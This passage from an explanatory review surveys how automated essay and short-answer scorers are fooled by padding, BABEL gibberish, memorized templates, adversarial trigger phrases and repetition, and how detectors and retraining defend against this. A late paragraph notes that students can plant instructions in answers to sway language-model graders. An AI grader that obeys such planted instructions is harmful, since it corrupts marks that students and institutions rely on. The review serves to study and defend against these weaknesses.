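Here $R_i$ is one of $N$ real answers and $T(R_i)$ is the same answer after the trick. The patent's example tricks are repeating the whole answer, adding words from the question, adding words from a prepared list, and replacing words with longer or rarer synonyms. It also covers combinations of these tricks.

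An average can make a trick look weaker than it is. If repetition raised 30 of 100 answers by one point, lowered 20 by one point and left the rest unchanged, $\Delta_T$ would be only +0.10. A student who knew which answers benefit could use repetition only in those and gain a full point on each.

Higgins and Heilman tested three of the best open-source systems from the 2012 short-answer competition. Cahill and colleagues report that some simple kinds of padding had a significant effect, and that the three systems differed greatly. They add that the study warned against estimating a scorer's weakness from its design alone. So the invented essay scorer above illustrates how fluent nonsense can pass, but only a test can show whether a particular product accepts it.

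A test on GRE essays gave less reason for concern. Isaac Bejar and three co-authors used software to replace up to 5% of the words with longer, rarer synonyms, imitating a student who has memorized a personal list of such words. According to Cahill and colleagues, 80% to 90% of the e-rater scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

### The BABEL generator

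Supporters of automated scoring had long argued that expert writers could fool the machines but students couldn't. Perelman tested this claim with a computer program, which is less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) over four weeks of weekly meetings.

BABEL takes up to three keywords and generates an essay of about 500 words by filling random sentence patterns with long, rare words. One essay includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The sentences are mostly grammatical and the paragraphs have transitions, but the essays are meaningless.

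All four scorers the team could test (e-rater, LightSide, My Access and EASE) gave the essays high marks. Pearson, a large education company, refused to give Perelman access to its scorer because he wanted to show "why it doesn't work", so the team couldn't test that one.

Perelman paid for practice GRE tests on a website to get e-rater's marks for 38 BABEL essays, 19 for each of the two GRE tasks. The table groups the marks on his page by essay length.

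| Length in words | Essays | Marked 4 | Marked 5 | Marked 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The average mark was 5.3 out of 6. To get beyond 500 words, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random. Better content can't explain why the long essays got higher marks, since none of them has any content. Another essay, which had 1,071 words, got a zero and a notice that it was too long to score.

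Length is a good proxy for quality in honest essays, which is why it affects scores. *Evaluation of the e-rater® Scoring Engine* explains that e-rater once flagged essays of more than 800 words as too long. When ETS researchers looked at the flagged essays of up to 1,000 words, they found that 35% on one task and 74% on the other had received the top mark. ETS then raised the limit to 1,000 words.

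E-rater marked these practice tests alone, and a BABEL essay would have done much worse in the real GRE, where a human also marks each essay. Under the rule in the ETS summary, e-rater only checks the human mark, which stands if the two marks differ by half a point or less. If they differ by more, a second human reads the essay. Perelman quotes a later ETS page that says the two marks are averaged when they closely agree. Under either rule, if the first human gave the gibberish a 1, another human would read it.

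### ETS builds a detector

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor replied in 2018 with a program that recognizes BABEL essays. Cahill and Flor worked at ETS, and Chodorow had taken part in the 2001 study. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five high-stakes writing tasks, two of them from a graduate school test. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5, and they did not trigger any of its existing flags. The 2016 version gave many more 3s on three of the tasks but nearly the same scores as before on the other two.

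The comparison set was about 97,000 real essays chosen because e-rater had given them similar marks, so the detector couldn't succeed just by flagging essays with high or low marks.

They then compared the two groups on each e-rater feature with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \,\bigl|F_{\text{BABEL}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\bigr|$$

$F(x)$ is the share of essays whose value for the feature is $x$ or less. $D$ is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if their values don't overlap. For rare vocabulary, $D$ was 1.00 on all five tasks. It was at least 0.97 for word length and overall grammaticality, but only 0.21 to 0.37 for mechanical errors, which were uncommon in both groups.

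BABEL's vocabulary was outside the range of real students' essays, but e-rater rewarded it anyway. Cahill and colleagues explain that e-rater uses only the value of each feature, not how unusual that value is. Linear content scorers have the same limitation.

The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it uses the features e-rater already computes. The researchers trained it on 80% of the essays, and it classified all 41,260 of the rest correctly. They then ran it on 434,656 real essays, and it flagged 90 according to their table, or about one in 4,800. The abstract gives the number as 76, but that counts only one of the five tasks. Human markers had given 58 of the 90 a zero or no score, 31 a score of 1, and the last a score of 2. In a high-stakes test, a flag would send the essay to another human, so a false alarm would not automatically fail the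 student.

A detector for one generator is a narrow tool, and the researchers also tried something more general. They represented each word as a row of numbers learned from news text, in which related words get similar rows, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of content words in an essay:

$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of content words and $v_i$ is the row for word $i$. The measure doesn't depend on how rare the words are. Cahill and colleagues point out that "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense when "rowdy" and "greed" replace "boisterous" and "gluttony". BABEL essays averaged 0.092 to 0.096, and real ones 0.103 to 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the fifth ($D$ = 0.60), where students summarize and compare two sources. A cutoff that caught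 most of the BABEL essays on that task would also catch many real ones.

### Does it matter if nobody writes like this?

Perelman answered that the detector is "a solution in search of a problem". No student can run BABEL in an examination room, and he had built it to expose what e-rater rewards. In his view the detector mainly helps ETS's public relations.

Both sides agree that students are unlikely to produce such text "naturally (or even from memory)", as Cahill and colleagues put it. This supports a common defence of automated scoring. Its defenders argue that writers in good faith don't submit nonsense, so a scorer only has to rank sensible essays correctly, and its proxies work well for those. On this view, a high mark for BABEL text isn't troubling, because the scorer wasn't meant to grade such text.

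The defence fails if students learn which proxies earn marks. Perelman expects them to memorize long words and inflate their sentences, and he doubts that a BABEL detector would notice. He cites ETS's own researchers, who found that e-rater marked essays from mainland China much higher than humans did, by 0.60 standard deviations on one GRE task. The researchers suggested, but had not tested, that coaching schools might be the reason, since students there memorize large chunks of text. A human may notice that such a passage doesn't quite fit the question, while e-rater detects only its good grammar and structure.

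The BABEL experiment doesn't establish how much coaching helps either, because its essays are extreme on several features at once, and a student who adds a few impressive words to a weak essay changes far less. Bejar's 5% test suggests that the gain from vocabulary alone is usually small. But the detector doesn't resolve Perelman's main complaint, because it flags one kind of nonsense without changing e-rater's scoring model, which still gives that nonsense a 3, 4 or 5.

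### EASE and four neural scorers

Because ETS's models are proprietary, outsiders can't easily repeat these experiments. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) instead tested five published scorers on the eight essay questions of the 2012 competition. One was EASE, an open-source program maintained by the online course provider edX. It uses n-grams, grammatical tags and the overlap between the essay and the question, and had come third among the competition's 154 teams. The other four were neural networks.

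The researchers altered 2,600 student essays in many ways, such as adding song lyrics, deleting the ending or damaging the grammar. In their example of damaged grammar, "Anita is going to the park for a walk" becomes "anita go 2 an park 4 the walk". EASE gave 83% of the grammar-damaged essays a higher mark than the originals. Across all five scorers the figure was 36%, which implies an average of about 24% for the four networks. In a survey of 200 people, 91% of those who judged such essays marked them lower.

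EASE raised the marks of about 82% of altered essays of every kind, so the 83% seems to have little to do with the damaged grammar. The figure also counts any increase, however small. For essays with added text, the average rise was 12% of the marking scale. Kabra and colleagues don't explain why EASE raised marks so consistently. It would have been useful to test whether marks also rose after changes that shouldn't affect them.

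They also submitted BABEL essays made from keywords in the questions. They write that almost all the models gave these essays at least 60% of the scoring range, but their table of marks doesn't support this. Here the marks are converted to percentages, with the lowest possible mark as 0% and the highest as 100%.

| Scorer | Average over 8 questions | Lowest and highest | Questions at 60% or more |
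|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPFLOW, recurrent network with a coherence measure | 34% | 20%, 40% | 0 |
| LSTM-MoT, recurrent network | 45% | 30%, 57% | 0 |
| EASE | 65% | 30%, 80% | 7 |
| Memory-Nets, compares essays with stored examples | 81% | 60%, 100% | 8 |
| BERT-based scorer | 92% | 87%, 97% | 8 |

Three of the five scorers fit the claim, but the other two never reached 60%. None came close to giving the essays the zero they deserved. The BERT-based scorer did worst, although its developers had trained it on shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays to make it harder to fool. BABEL essays repeat keywords from the question, and their paragraphs are no more out of order than those of other essays, so that training may not have covered them.

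Length may have helped BABEL's essays on some questions. Real answers to four of the eight questions average between 109 and 180 words, while BABEL's essays are normally about 500. But EASE gave its lowest percentage on one of those four, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Meaningless essays thus gain points from real words, much as shuffled short answers do. Essay scorers also reward polish and length, and BABEL's essays have plenty of both.

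### Memorized templates in live tests

Test takers have found it more practical to memorize a template, an essay with gaps for the topic, than to write nonsense. One template that circulates online opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank. It has advanced vocabulary, varied sentences and few errors, and it fits almost any question. Unlike a BABEL essay, it makes sense, but it says very little about the topic and shows little of the student's own English.

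*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson looks for templated essays in the Pearson Test of English, which people take for university admission, jobs and residence permits. The program compares each essay with short sections of known templates, so it can also recognize essays that mix several templates. It allows for small differences in wording, then counts the words that match neither a template nor the question. If 150 words of a 200-word essay match templates and another 20 repeat the question, only 30 words, or 15%, count as the student's own.

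A random forest uses these counts to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates. A detector trained directly on n-grams or adapted from a model such as BERT tends to learn the particular templates in its training data. The researchers instead kept the templates in a separate list, so staff can add a new one without retraining.

They trained the detector on 213 essays and tested it on 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 essays that humans had labelled as heavily templated (58%) and none of the other 51. This is encouraging, but the test was small. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable essays would have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 51. Human judgement is also an unreliable standard. When two people separately judged 4,000 responses for templates, they agreed on 77%. Markers often give the student the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognize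 it only after reading nearly the same words several times.

*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) had earlier made Pearson's case for using people and software together against such strategies. People are still needed, it seems, because test takers adapt to the detector. The share of essays it flagged fell steadily after its release. Samant and colleagues checked recent essays and social media and found that test takers had moved to new templates after influencers warned that the "algorithm had changed". Detections jumped after each update, then declined again. Pearson keeps the percentages and dates secret.

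More online videos now warn students that a template alone won't earn a high score. They say students must write about the question and fill the template's gaps with more than single words.

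## Do neural networks and large language models still reward nonsense?

An n-gram scorer has a fixed list of fragments, and a fragment outside the list adds nothing to the sum. In the worked example, the 30 n-grams of three to five characters in "nswvtnvakgxpm" added nothing, so the mark depended on the intercept and eight bigrams. A neural network, by contrast, computes a representation, a row of numbers, for any text it receives, and its last layer turns that row into a mark.

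The recurrent network in the 2020 experiment rejected only 53% of the adversarial answers. It builds part of its representation by scanning each word in windows of three, four and five letters. In the title string, these windows are the 30 n-grams that the n-gram scorer ignored. The network applies sets of weights called filters to them, and every filter produces a value for every window of its size, even if no student ever typed those letters in a row. A filter that learned to respond to part of a useful word may also respond weakly to similar letter sequences.

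BERT and most later language models use subword tokens instead. Their software has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces, and it splits any other word into pieces from that vocabulary. BERT's software takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest. For example, it splits the misspelling "affensive" into "af", "fen" and "sive". The vocabulary also contains single letters, so the software can split even "nswvtnvakgxpm" into many very short pieces. GPT models can split text into single bytes, the units in which computers store it, so they can encode any string.

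For a scorer that predicts the mark as a number, the last step looks familiar:

$$\text{mark} = b + \sum_j w_j h_j$$

The $h_j$ are the values in the network's representation of the whole answer, and a typical BERT scorer has several hundred of them. In an n-gram scorer, a string with no known fragments leaves only the intercept $b$. In the neural network, the $h_j$ are practically never all zero, so the mark for gibberish depends on the values the network computes for that string. Two random strings can get different marks, and the network may have no single default mark that a developer could look up.

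Transformers have one advantage, which is that they adjust the representation of each token to the tokens around it. The last layer therefore receives a different representation of "kg" after "2" than of "kg" between stray consonants, and a network could in principle learn to give credit only for the first. But sincere student answers contain no stray consonants, so training on them does not reward learning this distinction.

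### Two words that turned wrong answers into right ones

*Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, 2020) looked for short phrases that a student could put in front of any answer to improve its mark. The grader was a BERT model that compared each student answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or contradictory.

The search begins with a filler such as "the the the". A program then replaces the words one by one, using the network's gradients to find the replacements that make it most likely to mark wrong answers as correct. The researchers ran the search on 1,227 wrong answers about electricity. They then tested the best phrases on a different collection, with questions from biology, physics, geography and other sciences.

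In one of those questions, a girl has a brown mineral and a black one, and students explain how she can find out which is harder. One student wrote "that it stay the scratch", which the grader marked as incorrect. When the words "none exits" were added to the front, the grader marked the answer as correct.

| Test answers | Wrong answers accepted as written | Wrong answers accepted with the best phrase |
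|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| Answers to new questions | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Answers from new subjects | 22.0% | 37.1% |

The researchers chose the best phrases from 20 finalists using these same test answers, so the gains probably overstate the attack's effectiveness slightly. Two-word phrases worked better than longer ones.

Filighera and colleagues translate this into exam results. Suppose a student answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, the grader accepts all of those, and it also accepts a share $m$ of the wrong answers. The student reaches a pass mark of 50% if:

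$$p + (1-p)\,m = 0.5$$

When $m$ is 37.5%, $p$ is 20%, so the student needs to know the answer to only one question in five. Much of this comes from the grader's ordinary errors, since $p$ is already down to 31% when $m$ is 27.4%, the grader's rate without any trick.

The phrases also worked on a second BERT model trained in the same way. It accepted 27% of wrong answers to new questions, and 50% when "nowhere changes" was added to the front. At that rate, the average student could pass without a single correct answer. The phrases were found using only the first model, so keeping a scorer secret may not protect it.

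However, Willms and Padó (2022) point out in *A Transformer for SAG* that these phrases change the result only for answers that were already somewhat similar to the correct one. The phrases raise a score that was already near the boundary, much as "kg" does in the linear scorer.

Some tricks leave the answer looking more natural, such as inserting adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of graders built on the transformers BERT and T5 by 10 to 22 percentage points. Human graders found the altered answers less natural than the originals but were not significantly more suspicious of cheating. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues later tried the same trick on n-gram scorers. The problem extends beyond school science. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies three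 main types of gaming strategy against transformer graders in medical education and tries adversarial training as a remedy.

### Essay networks that ignored word order

In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) examined which words affect the scores that neural essay scorers give. They studied SkipFlow, a memory network and their own simple BERT-based scorer, all trained on the essay questions from the 2012 competition.

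Their tool was integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among the parts of its input. It compares the input $x$ with a baseline $b$, here an empty essay, and moves gradually from one to the other:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the scorer, and $a_i$ is the credit that part $i$ of the input receives. In a linear scorer with features of 0 or 1, the derivative is always the weight $w_i$, so the credit for "kg" would be its weight. The method also assigns credit in neural networks, where a word's influence can change with the words around it.

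The credits add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, the difference between the mark for the essay and the mark for an empty one. Singla and colleagues chose an empty baseline because an empty essay should get zero. If a scorer gives an empty essay some points, no word's credit will include them. Someone who inspects only the words' credits could therefore overlook a generous default mark in a network as easily as in an n-gram scorer.

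When the researchers removed a quarter of the words from each essay, starting with those that received the least credit, the BERT scorer kept about 95% of its original agreement with human markers. SkipFlow and the memory network tolerated even heavier cuts. Shuffling the sentences changed the marks by an average of 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. About half of the marks that changed went up. Shuffling the words had similar effects.

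In one example, the researchers kept only the 40% of words with the most credit and put them in random order. The three scorers gave the original essay 25, 16 and 4 points out of 30, and the scrambled words 26, 15 and 5, so each score changed by only one point. The paper concludes that all three behave like bag-of-words models, which use the words in a text but ignore their order.

The scorers gave credit to very different words. On a question about censorship in libraries, SkipFlow gave the most credit to on-topic words such as "censorship", "offensive" and "movies". BERT gave much of its credit to full stops, "the", "to", "and" and the marker that its software places at the start of every text, all of which also appear in a meaningless essay.

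In BABEL essays, the scorers of Singla and colleagues lowered the score for rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and raised it for more common words such as "celebration" and "demonstration". This differs from what Perelman found with e-rater, which has a feature for rare vocabulary. Neural scorers can still give BABEL essays high marks, and the BERT-based scorer that Kabra and colleagues tested gave them an average of 92% of the marking scale. But in scorers like those of Singla and colleagues, the points seem to come from ordinary words.

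### Three words worth half the scale

The same networks could also change a mark far too much when a few words were added. Singla and colleagues used a search like the one in Filighera's study to find phrases that raise or lower essay marks. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on question 5 raised every SkipFlow mark, by an average of half the scale. On question 2, adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of the marks, by an average of 0.3 of the scale.

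The paper describes this as three words in a 350-word essay, but essays on question 5 average about 150 words. The effect also varied much more than the paper's summary suggests. The table gives the share of essays whose marks rose when the researchers added the best three-word phrase for their question.

| Question | Average words | SkipFlow | BERT | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 68% | 71% | 67% |
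| 4 | 150 | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| 6 | 150 | 86% | 66% | 86% |
| 7 | 250 | 56% | 55% | 60% |
| 8 | 650 | 43% | 46% | 41% |

The phrases worked best on the two questions with the shortest essays, where three words make up a larger part of the text. On question 8 they raised fewer than half of the marks. With 20 added words, the figures for BERT ranged from 61% to 95%.

Many of the words in these phrases were rare in the training essays and appeared mainly in essays with particular marks. On question 4, "homesickness" and "adopt" were associated with the top mark, and the misspelling "conclution" with zero. The same kind of correlation can give "kg" a positive weight in an n-gram scorer. A large network that starts with general knowledge of English can evidently still learn such shortcuts from a small set of marked essays.

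### When the order of words did matter

Short-answer graders based on transformers don't necessarily ignore word order. Willms and Padó trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to compare student answers with reference answers, and then tested it. The model had also been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used two collections of student answers, one about electrical circuits and one about science more broadly.

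Shuffling the words lowered the grader's accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on questions about circuits but by only 2 to 4 points on the other questions. Willms and Padó suggest that the drop was larger for circuits because the direction of a relation matters in those answers, for example when they describe what is connected to what.

They then removed pronouns, prepositions and other function words and shuffled what was left. On new answers to familiar circuit questions, the share of correct answers the grader accepted fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers it rejected rose by almost seven. So it mostly rejected the damaged text, as a careful marker would. In the science collection, though, it still accepted most of the correct answers after the same changes.

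The difference from the essay scorers may come from the task more than the network. Essay length and vocabulary both correlate with high marks, and shuffling an essay's words changes neither. But a shuffled answer about a circuit may no longer state the fact that earns the mark. The RoBERTa grader also received a correct answer for comparison, which the essay scorers did not.

### Longer nonsense did better

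The same grader failed badly when Willms and Padó changed the length of the answers. They generated strings of random words in three lengths, and the grader should have rejected every string. The table gives the lengths of their printed examples.

| Random words | Length of example | Rejected, circuits | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 words | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Average | 34 words | 89.9% | 83.0% |
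| Long | 93 words | 43.0% | 33.0% |

The grader recognized short nonsense almost every time but accepted 57% to 67% of the long strings. Correct answers in the training data were longer on average, and the grader learned this pattern and applied it even to lengths that students rarely write. Lack of meaning can't explain the difference, because a long string of random words makes no more sense than a short one. A linear classifier similarly accepts inputs far from its training data when they fall on the accepted side of its boundary.

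Repeating real answers exploited the same association. One repetition lowered the grader's accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points, and two repetitions by 8 to 14. A student can do this by copying and pasting, without knowing anything about the subject, the grader or the words that raise its scores.

Repeating text still raises scores from more recent transformers. In a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, another model in the BERT family, scored essays an average of 0.93 points higher on a scale of 1 to 6 when the text appeared twice. That increase is almost a fifth of the scale, although the repetition added no new content. Repeated paragraphs had also inflated e-rater scores more than 20 years earlier.

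### A scorer that asks a language model what it sees

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got the opposite result from a scorer that uses a large language model differently. The scorer marks a situational judgement test, in which students read or watch a short scene and write what they would do. In one scene, two friends leading a group project quarrel about whether to impose a strict schedule, and students explain how the pair could have worked better with the group.

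The scorer has two parts. Language models from the GPT-5 series judge whether an answer shows particular behaviour, such as a way of managing disagreement. A regression then weights these judgements and calculates a mark from 1 to 5. The scorer still sums features, but they are judgements about content instead of letter sequences. The developers trained and evaluated it on 26,571 human-marked answers and report that it performed about as well as the human markers.

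To test robustness, Walsh and Ivan selected 545 answers by 318 students. They chose answers to all 30 questions from across the range of marks, so that marks could fall as well as rise. They then altered every answer and scored it again. The table gives Cohen's $d$, the change in the average mark divided by the typical spread of the marks.

| Added to the answer | Average words | Average mark | $d$ |
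|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scene | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Duplication lowered the average mark slightly but clearly, by 0.29 points. Summarizing the scene made answers 77% longer but had no effect on marks. These results are strong evidence that the scorer doesn't reward length itself. The contrast with DeBERTa isn't a clean comparison of two types of model, because the two systems mark different tests.

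Only the stock sentence helped, and only slightly. It is at least a claim about behaviour, that the student would approach the situation in a respectful and non-judgemental way. Students could memorize it, as test takers memorize essay templates. Walsh and Ivan did not test several such sentences together.

Elaborate language also raised marks only slightly. The researchers had a language model rewrite the answers for different reading levels, and differences of up to about six school grades hardly affected the marks. The average mark rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions, at a third-grade level, to 3.22 for the most complex, at a thirteenth-grade level. The simplest versions were also shorter, so they may have lost some content.

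### How much scrambling can it take?

Walsh and Ivan came closest to testing random strings when they damaged answers letter by letter. At an error rate of 30%, the program had a 30% chance of altering each character, by replacing it, deleting it or inserting a random letter next to it. The second column gives the chance that a five-letter word stays unchanged, which is $(1-e)^5$ for an error rate of $e$.

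| Error rate | Five-letter words left intact | Average mark | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.11 | – |
| 10% | 59% | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 33% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 17% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% | 8% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

At 30%, "results" in Walsh and Ivan's example becomes "esflts" and "robust" becomes "rnobstOo". A scorer that used only whole words would have lost most of its evidence, and about half of all letter pairs would also be gone. The language models apparently still recovered what most students meant, so the language-model scorer tolerates misspellings without giving separate credit to fragments.

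The marks fell steeply above 30%. Walsh and Ivan say that the texts then begin to look like random strings, and the falling marks suggest that the scorer gives little credit for unreadable text. But marks still varied widely at 50%, where the average was 1.70 and the standard deviation was 1.01. Since the minimum mark was 1, a spread that large means that at least one answer scored above 3.1. That answer may have deserved its mark if its meaning was still recoverable.

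Even at 50%, half the characters are the student's own and in the right order. Walsh and Ivan did not submit purely random strings or blank answers, so their results do not show the scorer's default mark. That mark should depend on whether the language models detect any relevant behaviour in gibberish and what mark the regression produces if they detect none, both of which would be easy to check.

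In another test, they scored fluent answers against questions they didn't belong to. When the new question tested a different skill, the average mark dropped from 3.11 to 1.69, and 35% of the answers received the minimum. When it tested the same skill, the average was 2.38 and only 13% received the minimum. An answer about teamwork in one scene therefore still earned some credit for generally suitable content in another scene about teamwork, though a student would lose about 0.7 points by relying on this.

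The results are encouraging, but they come from one scorer and one test, and the test has no factual answers that a student could get wrong. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. They caution that less capable language models may handle misspellings less well. They also recommend separate flags for unusual answers, because the scorer did not give every off-topic answer the lowest mark.

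### What moves a language model's mark?

Walsh and Ivan studied only the marks. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, altered the internal calculations of 25 open language models while the models marked English writing by students in Taiwan. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

The researchers read a mark from the probabilities that a model assigns to the digits it could write next:

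$$\text{expected mark} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} k\,p_k$$

Here $K$ is the highest mark, and $p_k$ is the probability of the digit $k$, calculated over the permitted digits only. Because these probabilities add up to 1, every input gets a mark. If a model gave equal probability to each digit from 0 to 6 for a meaningless text, the expected mark would be 3, the middle of the scale. A language model used in this way can therefore also have a generous default mark. Huang and colleagues did not submit nonsense, so this is only an illustration.

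The researchers tested whether the marking models treat grammar, vocabulary, relevance and other marking criteria separately. They took 26 good answers and had another language model write versions that were worse on one criterion at a time. Two trained human markers confirmed which criterion was worse in each version. The researchers then recorded the marking models' internal values for both versions and subtracted the average for the worsened answers from the average for the originals. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that represents, for example, better grammar. Adding this direction to the model's internal values while it marks an answer shows how the direction affects the mark.

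The directions for five of the six criteria raised the mark by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points. But the choice of direction hardly mattered. For an answer with damaged grammar, the grammar direction worked only about 2% better than the direction for another criterion, such as vocabulary. Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one main control over the mark.

Spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect. The direction for argument relevance had no detectable effect, although it was among the most distinct in the models' internal values. A scorer that relied mostly on surface polish and little on relevance would be easy to fool with fluent nonsense. Huang and colleagues do not claim this, and say only that their results suggest, but do not show, a reliance on surface features.

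Their caution seems right. The models were small by current standards, with at most about ten billion parameters, and their marks agreed poorly with human ones. The median correlation was 0.41, and none reached 0.8. Human markers also let a good overall impression influence their marks for separate criteria, so a shared control may partly reflect how people mark. Walsh and Ivan found that misspellings hardly affected their scorer's marks until the text was barely legible. Their system uses stronger models and prompts them about specific behaviour, which limits how much surface errors can affect the result.

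A student can also sway a language-model grader by putting instructions in an answer. This weakness is separate from lexical credit, the points a scorer gives for words or fragments that went with high marks in training. An n-gram scorer can't follow instructions and counts their words like any others. A language model may follow them even when it correctly identifies the answer as worthless, because it receives the marking task and the answer as one stream of text. A grader that ignores padding and scrambled letters may therefore still need a separate test for instructions placed in answers.

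## What stops a scorer from accepting nonsense, and what does it cost?

An n-gram scorer can accept nonsense because the text contains fragments with positive weights, because the default mark is a pass, or for both reasons. Developers can change what the scorer learns or check each answer before the scorer marks it. Ding and colleagues tried both approaches on their n-gram scorer, and each defence that rejected much more nonsense also did some harm to real answers.

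### Removing the fragments

The most drastic change was to retrain the scorer without character n-grams and single words, leaving only sequences of two to five words and the length of the answer as features. Ding and colleagues found that the retrained scorer rejected most kinds of nonsense completely but still accepted some text assembled from word n-grams, though less than 40% of it.

A string of random letters contains no known word sequence, so its mark in the retrained scorer depends only on the intercepts and the length. The scorer rejected every such string, which implies that its default mark was zero. On a question where the default is a passing mark, removing features would make the scorer accept more nonsense, because even less of the input would match the remaining features.

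The fix also lowered QWK on real answers and made scoring less tolerant of misspelling. Horbach and colleagues found that scorers without character n-grams lost only 0.02 in QWK at students' normal rate of misspelling, but those scorers kept single words. Misspellings affect word sequences more, because one misspelled word breaks every sequence that contains it. The table assumes that errors fall on words at random.

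| Words misspelled | Single words intact | Two-word sequences intact | Three-word sequences intact | Five-word sequences intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

A student who misspells one word in five loses a third of the two-word sequences and two thirds of the five-word ones. Very short answers are also a problem. "Bamboo" correctly answers the question about pandas' favourite food, but it contains no two-word sequence, so the scorer would have to treat it much like "carrots".

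A similar change helped the recurrent network less. Without its character input, the network rejected about 15% more of the character-level nonsense and random words, but it remained very vulnerable to most other kinds of nonsense.

### Adding grammar

Ding and colleagues also gave the n-gram scorer information about sentence structure. A parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and each link becomes a feature. For example, in "Pandas and koalas are both similar because they are both specialist species", the parser links "specialist" to "species" as an adjective. Adding the 1,000 most frequent links from the training answers raised the ARR by less than two percentage points. The gain was smallest for GPT-2 text, which is already grammatical. Adding sequences of word classes, such as noun-verb-noun, didn't help, and it made the scorer worse at rejecting some nonsense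 made from general text.

The weak result is unsurprising for a linear scorer. A shuffled answer lacks most of these links between words, but it still contains every word and fragment that earned credit before. Real students rarely write scrambled sentences, so training on their answers did little to shift credit from the words to the links.

### Training on shuffled answers

Training on shuffled answers can teach a scorer to reject nonsense. Ding and colleagues added 1,000 generated answers to the training data, trying several kinds of nonsense in turn. Shuffled correct answers gave the best balance between rejecting nonsense and scoring real answers accurately. The scorer then rejected most of the adversarial answers, including kinds it hadn't trained on, but still accepted some. Its QWK on real answers fell less than with the other changes.

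A shuffled answer has all the words of a good answer but is marked zero. "Bamboo" now occurs in many answers marked zero as well as in good ones, which reduces its weight, while "eat bamboo" remains mostly a sign of a good answer. The extra zeros probably also lower the default mark. On question 2, adding all 1,000 shuffled answers would raise the share of zeros in the training data from 13% to 51%. A lower default mark would help explain why shuffled answers also protect against random letters, even though the two have little in common.

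If a scorer gives less credit for single words and more for familiar sequences, a correct answer with unusual word order may lose points. Language learners are likely to write such answers.

Training on other kinds of nonsense would protect less broadly. Random letters would lower the weight of the bigram "kg" but hardly change the weights of whole words such as "koala" or "eucalyptus", so a list of nouns from the question would keep nearly all its credit.

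### Does the protection carry over to new tricks?

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested this on a transformer grader called ACTA, using 36,735 answers to 71 questions from a medical school exam. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. For each new answer, ACTA finds the most similar one in a collection that humans have marked as correct or incorrect. If the two are similar enough, ACTA gives the new answer the same label. Training on nonsense adds wrong answers to this collection, so ACTA matches similar wrong answers to those instead of to correct ones.

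The researchers simulated three things a student who doesn't know the answer might do: copy words from the description of the patient, summarize the case, or list several diagnoses of which one is right. The exam's rules count such a list as wrong. They trained ACTA on all three kinds of answer, then repeated the experiment with one kind used only for testing. The table shows the share of these wrong answers that each grader accepted. The last column is for GPT-4, a general language model from 2023 that received marking instructions but no training on the task.

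| Kind of wrong answer | ACTA before | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Several diagnoses, one correct | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

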